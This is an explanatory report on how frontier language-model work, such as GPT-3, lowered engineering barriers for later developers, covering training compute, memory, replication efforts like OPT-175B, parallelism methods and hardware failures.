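# How frontier AI development lowers the engineering barriers for later developers

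## What does a developer need in order to train a large language model?

A large language model is a computer program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a passage is. By repeatedly adding a likely piece of text, it can answer questions, translate or write software. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Frontier developers are the few organisations that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Later developers reach a capability after someone else has shown it. A barrier to entry is anything a developer must have or solve before it can train a model of a given capability, such as chips, money, code, know-how, data or staff. The first organisations to train very large models faced engineering problems that nobody had solved at that scale, and they later published, sold or unintentionally revealed many of their solutions. People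 disagree about how much easier this has made things for later developers, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly what a training run involves.

### Parameters, tokens and the two stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are usually a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, a long list of numbers that start out more or less random. During training, the program takes a stretch of text and uses the parameters in a series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. It compares this prediction with the token that actually followed. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would have affected the error (the parameter's gradient) and adjusts the parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

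GPT-3, a model from the American company OpenAI, is a convenient example because OpenAI published the size of the model and of its training run. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters for every token, and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. Each update used at most 3.2 million tokens, so training took at least 93,000 updates, each of which adjusted all 175 billion parameters.

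The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and carry out particular tasks. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without post-training by describing a task in the prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples, and letting the model continue the text. Developers now put much more into post-training. A large part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer sets the model a goal, such as solving a hard mathematics problem, and strengthens whatever behaviour reaches it. American firms use more than half of their computing resources on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

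### How much arithmetic a training run takes

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A short formula gives a good approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Brown and colleagues derive the formula in an appendix. To make a prediction, the program performs two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. To learn from the error, it then works backwards through the network and computes two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate results passed between layers. Each set takes about as much computation as the prediction, which adds four operations for a total of six. The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates the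 tokens of a passage to one another, because attention typically took less than 10% of the total compute in models of that period.

For GPT-3, the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. (The GPT-3 paper gives 3.14 × 10²³ because the exact parameter count is 174.6 billion.) The table of models in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) shows that developers can spend similar amounts of compute in different ways. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 325 billion tokens, which works out to about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, for about 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The table lists the same compute figures, probably calculated with the same formula. Some newer models use a mixture of experts, an architecture in which each token uses only a few of the model's many sub-networks.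 For these models, N should count only the parameters that a token uses.

Developers train language models mostly on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that perform many simple calculations at once. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 GPUs. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, estimate that a single V100 would need about 288 years to train GPT-3. A thousand V100s would need about three and a half months if the work divided perfectly among them and none were ever idle.

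### Why this was an engineering problem

Memory is the first reason the work does not divide perfectly. Training takes up far more of it than the finished model does. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft paper on fitting large models into limited memory, gives the now-standard accounting. It assumes mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic on two-byte numbers for speed but keeps four-byte copies where rounding would otherwise erase small adjustments. It also assumes Adam, a common procedure for updating parameters that keeps two running averages for each one.

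| What the chips must hold | Bytes per parameter | For GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| The parameter, as a two-byte number | 2 | 350 GB |
| Its gradient | 2 | 350 GB |
| A four-byte copy of the parameter | 4 | 700 GB |
| Running average of its gradients | 4 | 700 GB |
| Running average of their squares | 4 | 700 GB |
| Total | 16 | 2,800 GB |

A leading chip of the time held 32 gigabytes, so GPT-3's 2.8 terabytes would fill 88 of them. Training also needs more memory for the intermediate results of each calculation. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that these take up around 60 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters processing 32 passages at once, even with a technique that discards most of the results and recomputes them later.

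The sixteen-byte convention, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses, may overstate how much memory OpenAI needed. The credits of the GPT-3 paper mention memory optimisations for training entirely in half precision, which uses two-byte numbers. If OpenAI did without the four-byte copy and kept everything else in two bytes, the total falls to 1.4 terabytes, which still requires 44 chips.

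Many companies could have bought 88 chips, or even a thousand. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million for the cloud computing used to train GPT-3, which is not a large sum for a big technology firm. The hard part was making the chips work as one machine. The simplest way to use many chips is to put a complete copy of the model on each, feed every copy different text and average the gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues report that this method runs out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters on 32-gigabyte chips. Buying more chips doesn't help, because each new chip also has to hold a complete copy.

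So the developer has to split the model itself across chips, which must repeatedly exchange intermediate results, and the links between servers are much slower than those inside one. The ZeRO paper reports a test in which a model of 40 billion parameters was spread over two servers using the best existing software in its comparison. Each V100 reached about 5 trillion operations a second, a utilisation (the share of peak speed a run actually uses) of less than 5%. At that speed, training GPT-3 would take roughly 2,000 chip-years, whereas the estimate of 288 assumes about 35 trillion operations a second. A developer with money but no better method would have paid about seven times as much for the same model.

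### What a developer must have

A developer needs chips to train a large language model, but also much else. The GPT-3 paper includes credits that list who did each task, and together with the technical appendices they provide a fair inventory of the other requirements.

The chips need a network fast enough to carry all that traffic. OpenAI trained on part of a "high-bandwidth cluster" that Microsoft provided, and its engineers split the model to minimise the data moving between servers. OpenAI also needed software that did not come with the chips. One researcher wrote an early version of the codebase and the memory optimisations, and two more developed an early scheme for splitting the model. Another wrote fast kernels (the small programs that run directly on a GPU), and six people tuned the clusters to run the largest models efficiently.

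The architecture specifies what a model's layers compute, how many there are and how they connect. OpenAI had little to invent for GPT-3, which has 96 layers and mostly repeats the design of its predecessor, GPT-2, with a change to the attention step. Earlier work had also suggested that the model's exact proportions matter little within a broad range. The recipe, meaning the settings that govern training, takes more care. Brown and colleagues raised the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment, over the first 375 million tokens and then lowered it to a tenth of its highest value by the 260-billionth token. They started with batches of 32,000 tokens and increased them a hundredfold. A developer who lacks such figures has to find workable ones by trial, which is expensive at this scale.

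Developers have to process training data even when it is free. OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 570 gigabytes. Its researchers trained a classifier to select pages that resembled text they already trusted, removed near-duplicates, and added books, Wikipedia and a separate collection of web pages.

A developer also needs staff and capital. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, several of whom specialized in a single part of the system. Capital pays for the final training run and for whatever goes wrong. After training GPT-3, the team found that a bug had left passages from some of its tests in the training data, but retraining the model was too expensive. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) now puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model at several billion dollars. It lists five companies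 that have been able to spend that much and judges that three of them have had little success. This is one commentator's judgment, and the companies would surely dispute it. Still, nobody in the field seems to think that money is enough. Pilz and colleagues, whose model treats compute as the main determinant of capability, add in a footnote that training with large amounts of it is a sophisticated engineering challenge that requires talented researchers.

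### Knowledge barriers and spending barriers

Some items on this list are knowledge barriers, and others are spending barriers. A developer overcomes a knowledge barrier by learning something that someone else already knows. Because information costs almost nothing to copy, one organisation's solution can serve all the others. A spending barrier remains even for a developer that has all the relevant knowledge, and each developer has to pay to overcome it.

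Having the complete code, settings and records of an earlier run would meet one kind of requirement but not the other. A newcomer with OpenAI's files from 2020 would no longer have to work out how to split 2.8 terabytes across a few hundred chips, but it would still have to perform 3.15 × 10²³ operations on hardware it had bought or rented. Most requirements have a part of each kind.

| Requirement | What knowledge can remove | What only spending can remove |
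|---|---|---|
| Chips | Waste, through higher utilisation | Purchase or rent, and electricity |
| Network | Needless traffic between chips | Cables, switches, fast links |
| Software | Nearly all of it, once the code is public | Engineers' time to adapt and run it |
| Architecture | Nearly all of it, once someone describes it | Experiments with new designs |
| Recipe | The search for settings that others have published | Trial runs for settings that nobody has |
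| Data | Methods of filtering; whole datasets, if public | Licences, specialist work, processing |
| Staff | Part of the need for rare experience | Salaries |
| Capital | Part of the total | The remainder |

The line between the columns can shift, because knowledge reduces how much a developer has to spend. Pilz and colleagues express this as p = fₐ(fₕ(i)). A developer invests i dollars in compute. The function fₕ, the price performance of hardware, converts the dollars into a number of operations, and fₐ, the efficiency of the algorithms, converts the operations into performance p. When either function improves, a given performance costs less (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect). Every developer who shares in the improvement gets both effects at once. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a laboratory short of compute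 to keep up. It can copy the frontier laboratories' innovations, use its rivals' models, for instance to generate training text, or develop better algorithms and data of its own, and only the last of these could take it past the leaders.

Money can also substitute for missing knowledge, since a rich developer can hire people who have done the work before or pay for experiments to rediscover what those people know. A developer may also have only part of the knowledge it needs. *Is the cat out of the bag*, an essay adapted from an April 2025 memo, argues that most advances in AI were visible in rough outline years ahead, and that developers then had to find the working details by experiment. If so, a published idea may lower the barrier less than published code does, and code may lower it less than a colleague who remembers why the last run failed. Developers who later tried to reproduce GPT-3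 had the idea and many of the details from the paper, but they didn't have OpenAI's code or staff.

This report examines the claim that once one developer solves a problem, it stays solved for everyone, so each capability becomes easier to reach after someone has reached it. The main competing claim is that each new frontier costs more than the last, so later developers may no longer face the old barriers but still be unable to afford to reach the new frontier.

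## How long did it take others to reproduce GPT-3?

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 but did not release the training code or the model's weights. Seven months later DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, had a better model called Gopher. Nobody published a deliberate copy of about the same quality and shared its weights with outside researchers until 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. Both figures come from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study that Ben Cottier completed in late 2022.

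Cottier examined nine models closely, including GPT-3 itself. He called a model GPT-3-like if it learned to predict text token by token, used all its parameters for every token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Seven of the nine qualified. For each model he recorded dates, training compute, cost, the size of the core team and performance relative to GPT-3. He used public sources and consulted about 30 people, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. Developers seldom publish their costs, so most of the cost figures are estimates, often with a tenfold range.

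| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training finished (estimate) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2020 | Better |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | June 2021 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | July 2021 | Better |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | November 2021 | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | January 2022 | Worse |
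| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | January 2022 | Similar |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | July 2022 | Similar |

The two headline figures have different endpoints. Gopher's seven months end when DeepMind finished training it, a year before DeepMind published anything about it. OPT-175B's 23 months end with publication, but Meta had finished training it in January 2022, a little over 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cottier guesses, with little confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. If so, DeepMind finished training Gopher 14 months after that, and Meta finished training OPT-175B 27 months after. DeepMind also had a head start. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up its language models soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, and that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push.

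### Replication, incremental research and open publication

Cottier distinguishes several ways in which a model can spread. In replication, a developer trains a new model from random starting values, using the original's architecture, and comes within 2% of its benchmark scores. In incremental research, a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result. In open publication, the original developer, or someone with its permission, releases the model, code or data to the public.

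Most developers that matched GPT-3 did so through incremental research. Cottier counts nine models made this way before OPT-175B. DeepMind and Google trained larger networks, AI21 Labs changed how its model divides text into tokens, and several Asian companies trained models on Korean or Chinese text. A company able to build GPT-3 gains little from building the same thing again, so the wait for an exact copy is a poor measure of how long other developers lacked the ability to make one.

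Outsiders had to wait longer for a GPT-3-like model they could run themselves, because none of those nine models had widely available weights. Meta gave approved researchers access to OPT-175B, and Cottier estimates that hundreds to thousands of people could obtain it. A few months later, anyone could download BLOOM. From then on, open publication gave more people direct access to a GPT-3-like model than replication and incremental research had.

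### How Meta trained OPT-175B

In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) describe reusing existing work where they could. They largely followed the published settings for GPT-3, partly to reduce the risk of an unstable run. They took their method for setting the initial parameters from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's public training software, which already included a script for a model of GPT-3's size. Much of the training text also came from existing public collections. They removed near-duplicates and dropped parts of one collection that seemed to make a smaller test model unstable.

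Meta trained the model on 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the successor to the V100. Each performed up to 147 trillion operations a second, about 47% of its peak. At that speed the run should have taken just over a month, but it took about two. The engineers kept a log of what went wrong. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* explains that the company released the full log so that other researchers could build on the work more easily.

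Hardware failures forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Each time, they paused training, ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty servers, removed them and resumed from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the run's state). They replaced servers more than 100 times over the two months. From the difference between the replacements and the manual restarts, Zhang and colleagues infer that the run also restarted automatically at least 70 times. Together, the manual and automatic restarts come to nearly two interruptions a day. If each server held eight chips, as is usual for A100s, the run used 124 servers at a time, nearly the same as the number of replacements.

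*OPT-175B*, an online reference page about the model, reports that the log runs to 114 pages and covers 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. It estimates that the job was running for only 52% to 59% of the time. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the calculation assumes the highest reported speed throughout and so counts slow running as lost time.

The other recurring problem was divergence, in which the model's prediction error starts to climb instead of falling. The team usually went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. Zhang and colleagues noticed that divergences tended to coincide with a spike in the values produced by the network's final layer and a collapse in the loss scale, a multiplier that keeps very small gradients from rounding to zero in two-byte arithmetic. They therefore restarted from checkpoints where the loss scale was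 still at least 1 and after which the final layer's values would fall.

They tried other remedies while the run was under way. Early on, they lowered the cap on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped. Resetting the loss scale let the run recover from some divergences but not all. They replaced Adam with a simpler update procedure, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. A newer version of Megatron eased the problem and made training faster. These remedies required people who could interpret the signs of instability and enough computing time to try things that might not work, but they didn't require a new theory of why large models become unstable.

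Meta's finished model roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 standard language tasks and did worse on three, while both models' results were erratic on the other three. When the prompt included worked examples, Meta's model did somewhat worse on average. Cottier puts its average accuracy about two percentage points below GPT-3's, which only just meets his definition of a replication. Under a slightly stricter definition, Meta's model would not have counted, and the time to reproduce GPT-3 would have been longer. But a gap of two points may mean little, because Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-3's published score on one of the tasks when they tested OpenAI's own model.

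Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days from its start to the trained model, so Meta must have begun about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper, when most of the 23 months had already passed. Meta had already trained similar models with up to 13 billion parameters, and a group without that experience would have needed longer.

### What a copy cost

Rethink Priorities gives these estimates for the original and the copy, with 90% confidence ranges in brackets:

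| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

By central estimates, the cost of the final training run fell sevenfold in two years, but the figure for GPT-3 is so uncertain that the fall could be anywhere from threefold to nineteenfold. Better chips account for much of the fall. An A100 could do this kind of work up to six times as efficiently as a V100, and by 2022 Google's cloud service charged similar prices for both. Published methods and software also helped, mainly by making the engineering easier.

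A further saving arrived too late for Meta. In March 2022 DeepMind published the results behind Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text than Gopher, including a formula for the prediction error L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

With GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives an error of about 2.00. Cottier found that a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, would reach the same error with the least compute. Training it would take 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 used. A model that small is also much easier to split across chips, although the developer has to find four times as much text. The formula predicts average error on text, and two models with the same error can still differ on particular tasks.

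A developer can also make up for inexperience with money, at least to some extent. Cottier's model of the total compute budget B comes to:

B = R × K × d / U

R is what the final run would cost at the ordinary rental price if every chip worked at peak speed. For GPT-3's compute on A100s in 2022, this is about 280,000 chip-hours at $2.93 each, or $820,000. K is the project's total compute divided by the compute for its final run, so it rises with trials and failures. The factor d is the fraction of the rental price the developer pays, and U is utilisation.

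An expert laboratory that owns its chips (d = 0.3), reaches 50% utilisation and uses as much compute on preparation as on the final run (K = 2) would pay just under $1 million. A less experienced team that rents its chips at a moderate discount (d = 0.63), reaches 30% utilisation and uses five times the compute of the final run in total would pay about $8.6 million. Cottier concludes that in 2022 only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with about $2 million. He thinks four people with $10 million could have done it if they had two years of combined full-time experience with models of at least a billion parameters. He admits that the model is crude, but it gives a rough estimate of how much inexperience adds to the cost.

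### Obstacles and aids

Cottier ranks access to compute as the largest obstacle. By his estimate, the average project to build a GPT-3-like model spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. Collecting the raw text for GPT-3's dataset would have cost well under $1 million. He ranks machine-learning and engineering expertise second, though he concedes that salaries understate this barrier, because a team with enough money to hire an engineer may still not find one. One researcher told him that the main obstacle for universities was hiring people to write the training software, a skill that a doctorate does not usually teach or reward.

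Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that helped later developers. Few people searched for GPT-3 on Google in the six weeks after the paper appeared, but interest rose sharply in July 2020, when early users posted demonstrations of the model writing working computer code. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, so they mainly gained evidence that scaling up a language model was worth the money. OpenAI would still have provided that evidence if it had withheld the paper's technical appendices. Cottier guesses that the evidence sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a range of one to 18.

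Sponsored compute was the second most important factor, mostly for groups that could not pay for their own. French research agencies provided about €3 million worth of computing for BLOOM, a model built by an open collaboration led by the AI company Hugging Face. The cloud company CoreWeave let EleutherAI use its chips for free to train GPT-NeoX-20B, and in return learned what its hardware needed to train large models.

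Cottier ranks open-source training tools third. The developers of OPT-175B, BLOOM, GPT-NeoX-20B and Jurassic-1-Jumbo all used Megatron-LM, which saved each team much of the time needed to work out how to divide a model among chips. In *Publication decisions for large language models*, another part of the study, he estimates that access to GPT-3's own training code would have saved EleutherAI two months and Meta two weeks. He also thinks that publishing all of a model's settings saves someone who copies it about 8% of the compute. These savings are modest, and the code would have saved less time for Meta because it had more experience.

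### Does the lack of a copy prove that others couldn't make one?

EleutherAI is a research group founded to replicate GPT-3. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the group as working entirely in public, so that anyone can watch and contribute at every stage. Its largest model had 20 billion parameters and used less than a third of GPT-3's compute. Cottier treats this as an unsuccessful attempt.

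Sid Black, the main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the team had been short of chips rather than skill, and could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more. After reading a draft of the study, he put the chance that they could have done so at 40% to 50%. Cottier thought even this was too high, because the team never had to deal with the problems of a full-sized run. But Cottier's own estimates are hard to reconcile, since he gives much the same claim a 65% chance in one part of the study and "more than 20%" in another.

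The objection is strong, because a list of finished models leaves out every group that could have trained one but lacked a sponsor or preferred to do something else. By the spring of 2022, groups also had less reason to try, since researchers could ask Meta for a copy of its model and DeepMind had shown that 175 billion parameters was too many for that amount of compute. The list therefore probably makes the skill look scarcer than it was. The objection does less to weaken Cottier's ranking of compute as the main obstacle, since Black said chips were what his team lacked.

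### How the forecasts turned out

Cottier estimated a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models. He argued that they would want to protect their lead and commercial secrets, and to avoid regulation and blame for misuse. OpenAI published less within months, when its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and method. Cottier was also 65% confident that Google would open-source fewer of its best language models. Google has since kept the weights of its leading Gemini models private while releasing those of a smaller family called Gemma.

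He expected models as capable as GPT-3 to spread faster as chips, algorithms and public tools improved. In February 2023 Meta reported that its 13-billion-parameter model, LLaMA-13B, beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, and by 2026 anyone could download far stronger models. He also predicted that future leading models would be at least as hard to replicate as GPT-3, with compute still the main obstacle. Second Thoughts now puts the cost of developing a cutting-edge model at several billion dollars, which fits that prediction.

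In 2022 Cottier estimated that the compute for even the largest deployment of a GPT-3-like model would cost about a fifth as much as developing it, and he advised people who wanted to limit the spread of such models to concentrate on development. He later wrote that he had greatly underestimated how widely companies would deploy them, and that the most commercially successful models use much more compute in deployment than in development. A later developer that wants to match a leader's business as well as its model has to pay for deployment compute too.

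## How is one model trained on thousands of chips?

Several of the groups that trained GPT-3-like models used Nvidia's Megatron-LM, so they did not have to invent a way to divide a model among chips. Engineers call each way of dividing the work a form of parallelism. Each form saves memory or time but has a drawback, usually more traffic between chips or more time in which chips sit idle, so large runs combine several.

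### Copies of the model

In data parallelism, the simplest method, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and the chips average their gradients. This saves time and needs little communication, since the chips exchange gradients only once per update, but it wastes memory because every chip stores the same numbers. Narayanan and colleagues also point out that a run cannot use more copies than there are passages in a batch, and that chips become inefficient before reaching that limit because each has too little work.

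ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), the Microsoft method from 2019, keeps data parallelism but removes the duplicates. Training needs sixteen bytes per parameter, and twelve of these are optimiser state, made up of the four-byte copy of the parameter and the two running averages. In ZeRO's first stage, each of N chips keeps this state for only one Nth of the parameters. The second stage divides the gradients in the same way. The third divides the parameters, which the chips fetch from one another shortly before they need them. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 chips, the memory needed on each chip falls from 120 gigabytes to 31, then 17, then 1.9.

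The first two stages of ZeRO add no traffic. To average gradients, each chip ordinarily collects the total for its own share of the parameters and then sends that total to all the others. With ZeRO, the chip updates its share of the parameters between these two steps and sends out the new parameters instead. The third stage adds 50% to the traffic, according to Rajbhandari and colleagues. A developer relying on ZeRO alone would need that stage for GPT-3, because GPT-3's two-byte parameters alone take up 350 gigabytes. The third stage would divide the total of 2,800 gigabytes among 1,024 chips, leaving 2.7 gigabytes on each.

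Fitting a model into memory does not reduce the computation needed to train it. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that about a thousand V100s could hold a trillion-parameter model but might need more than a year to train it. *MegaTrain* (2026) describes a system that trains models with over 100 billion parameters on a single GPU by keeping the parameters in the host computer's memory and streaming them through the GPU. But at the speed Meta got from each A100 when it trained OPT-175B, one A100 would need 68 years to train GPT-3.

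### Pieces of the model

Tensor parallelism divides a single matrix multiplication among chips. Much of the work in a layer consists of two multiplications with a simple nonlinear function f between them:

Y = f(XA), then Z = YB

Here X is the layer's input, and A and B are matrices of parameters. In Megatron-LM's scheme for two chips, each chip holds half the columns of A, so it can compute half of Y completely and apply f without data from the other chip. Each chip also holds the matching half of B's rows and multiplies its half of Y by them. The chips then add their results to get Z. Dividing A by rows instead would give each chip only part of every sum, and the chips would have to exchange those parts before applying f.

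This saves memory and time, since each chip stores half the parameters and does half the arithmetic. But the chips must combine results twice per layer on the way forward and twice on the way back, which for GPT-3's 96 layers means 384 exchanges for every group of passages. Links between servers are too slow for that, so engineers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server. Narayanan and colleagues found that it works well for models of up to about 20 billion parameters on servers with eight 80-gigabyte A100s.

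Pipeline parallelism assigns different layers to different chips. It saves memory and needs little traffic, because a chip passes on only the results of its last layer. The cost is idle time, since the later chips have nothing to do until the earlier ones finish. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, reduced the wait by dividing each batch into micro-batches. The first stage can then start on the second micro-batch while the second stage works on the first. With p stages and m micro-batches, the last stage waits p − 1 steps and then works for m. Every stage is idle for the same number of steps in total, so the idle share is:

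(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With eight stages and a single micro-batch, the chips are idle seven-eighths of the time. With 32 micro-batches, they are idle 7/39 of the time, or 18%. Huang and colleagues call the loss almost negligible once there are four times as many micro-batches as stages, which seems to understate it. In their test with 32 micro-batches, going from two stages to eight made training 3.5 times as fast, not four times, and the formula for idle time gives 3.4.

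Using more micro-batches would reduce idle time further, but it requires a larger batch, and very large batches can slow learning. Narayanan and colleagues instead give each chip several separate groups of layers. With v groups per chip, idle time falls by a factor of v, and traffic between chips rises by the same factor.

Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Each chip stores some of the experts, and the network carries each token to the chips that hold its experts and then carries the results back. This makes room for very large models such as DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. But any chip may have to send data to any other, twice in each layer. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains that each token goes to nine experts, so the speed of the network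 limits how fast the model can run.

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, combined these methods to train a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 GPUs. The engineers divided each layer over eight chips and the layers over eight stages, so 64 chips held one copy of the model and the cluster held 192 copies. Each batch had 6,144 passages, or 32 per copy. If each micro-batch was a single passage, a simple pipeline would have been idle 18% of the time, as in the example above. They gave each chip six groups of layers, which would reduce the idle share to about 3.5%. Narayanan and colleagues found that a poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve a run's speed.

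### From private code to free libraries

Most of these methods became public before GPT-3 or soon after. Google released GPipe as a free library in 2018, but it was part of Lingvo, one of Google's own frameworks. Seventeen months later, *torchgpipe* (2020) offered the same method for PyTorch, a free framework that many more researchers used. Nvidia put Megatron-LM on GitHub, first with tensor parallelism and by 2021 with all three of the methods that ByteDance later combined. Microsoft released ZeRO in its DeepSpeed library, and planned to have the first two stages out by the end of May 2020, the month of the GPT-3 paper. PyTorch later added its own version of ZeRO, fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which Meta used to train its Llama 3 models. Nvidia and Microsoft had a commercial reason to release these tools, since Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents them out.

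Good code for expert parallelism took longer to appear. Xinhua's *DeepSeek's Open Source Week showcases commitment to open, collaborative AI ecosystem* (2025) lists the five code repositories that DeepSeek released over five days in February 2025. They include a fast attention kernel, parallelism strategies, a file system and DeepEP, which DeepSeek (2025) called the first open-source communication library for expert parallelism. It overstates the release to say, as people sometimes do, that DeepSeek released its training code. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's forum notes in *DeepSeek-R1* that the company opened many components and tools, but that the R1 model does not count as open-source AI.

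A small team can therefore download counterparts of much of the software that OpenAI's staff wrote for GPT-3, including the scheme for splitting the model, the memory optimisations and the fast kernels. ByteDance built MegaScale on top of the free library Megatron-LM, and its comparison of the two gives a rough idea of how good the free software is. On 12,288 GPUs, MegaScale reached 55.2% utilisation and Megatron-LM reached 41.2%. A developer using only Megatron-LM would have needed about a third more chip time, and part of that difference comes from changes ByteDance made to the model itself. Better software had made a much larger difference in 2019, when Rajbhandari and colleagues reported that ZeRO trained models with 100 billion parameters more than ten times as fast as the best existing system.

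### Why larger runs stop more often

Utilisation describes how well the chips work while the run is going, but large runs stop often. In ordinary training, every chip waits for the others before each update, so one broken GPU halts them all. If each chip fails on average once in T hours, and failures are independent, a run on n chips will have a failure every T/n hours on average. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives an example from Alibaba, where a server had a 1.5% chance of failing on any given day. A thousand GPUs fill 125 servers, and the chance that none of the servers fails in a day is 0.985¹²⁵, or about 15%.

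The rule assumes that the chips are equally reliable, which they often aren't. According to *TrainMover* (2024), Meta found that a job on 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours on average before a failure. By the rule, a job on 16,384 GPUs should have lasted about half an hour. The largest Llama 3 model trained on about that many and averaged 2.7 hours between failures.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of that run. Meta had planned 47 of them, mostly for maintenance, and the other 419 were unexpected. A later Meta paper, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, gives the causes for a training job on about 32,000 GPUs:

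| Cause of unexpected interruption | Llama 3 | Later job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU processor | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| GPU memory (HBM) | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe links | Not listed | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Silent data corruption and numerical errors | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%) |
| Other | 104 (25%) | 230 (34%) |
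| Total | 419 | 678 |

(The Llama 3 paper gives 30.1% for faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 is 35%.) The later paper does not give the length of the period it covers, so only the shares are comparable. Meta's engineers had learned to deal with faulty processors, partly by removing suspect GPUs early, and other parts of the machine then became the main problem. So some of what a developer learns from one generation of hardware goes out of date with the next.

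### Saving and restarting

A checkpoint limits how much work a failure destroys. For a model trained with Adam, it has to contain the four-byte parameters and both running averages, which for GPT-3 would be 2.1 terabytes. After a failure, every chip loads the last checkpoint and the run repeats the steps since then. If failures come every F minutes, a restart takes R minutes and checkpoints are I minutes apart, the share of time lost is roughly:

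(R + I/2) / F

The term I/2 reflects that a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. At Llama 3's rate of one interruption every 2.8 hours, ten-minute restarts and half-hourly checkpoints would have wasted about 15% of the run. Meta reports losing less than 10%. The run needed significant manual intervention only three times, whereas the OPT-175B team manually restarted its much smaller run at least 35 times.

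More frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a failure, but only if saving them is quick. In MegaScale, each GPU takes a few seconds to copy its state into the server's ordinary memory, then resumes training while a background program moves the copy to permanent storage. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a later system that saves after every step and keeps backups on other servers. This slowed training by less than 1%, while saving every step with Megatron-LM's standard method cut the speed by more than half.

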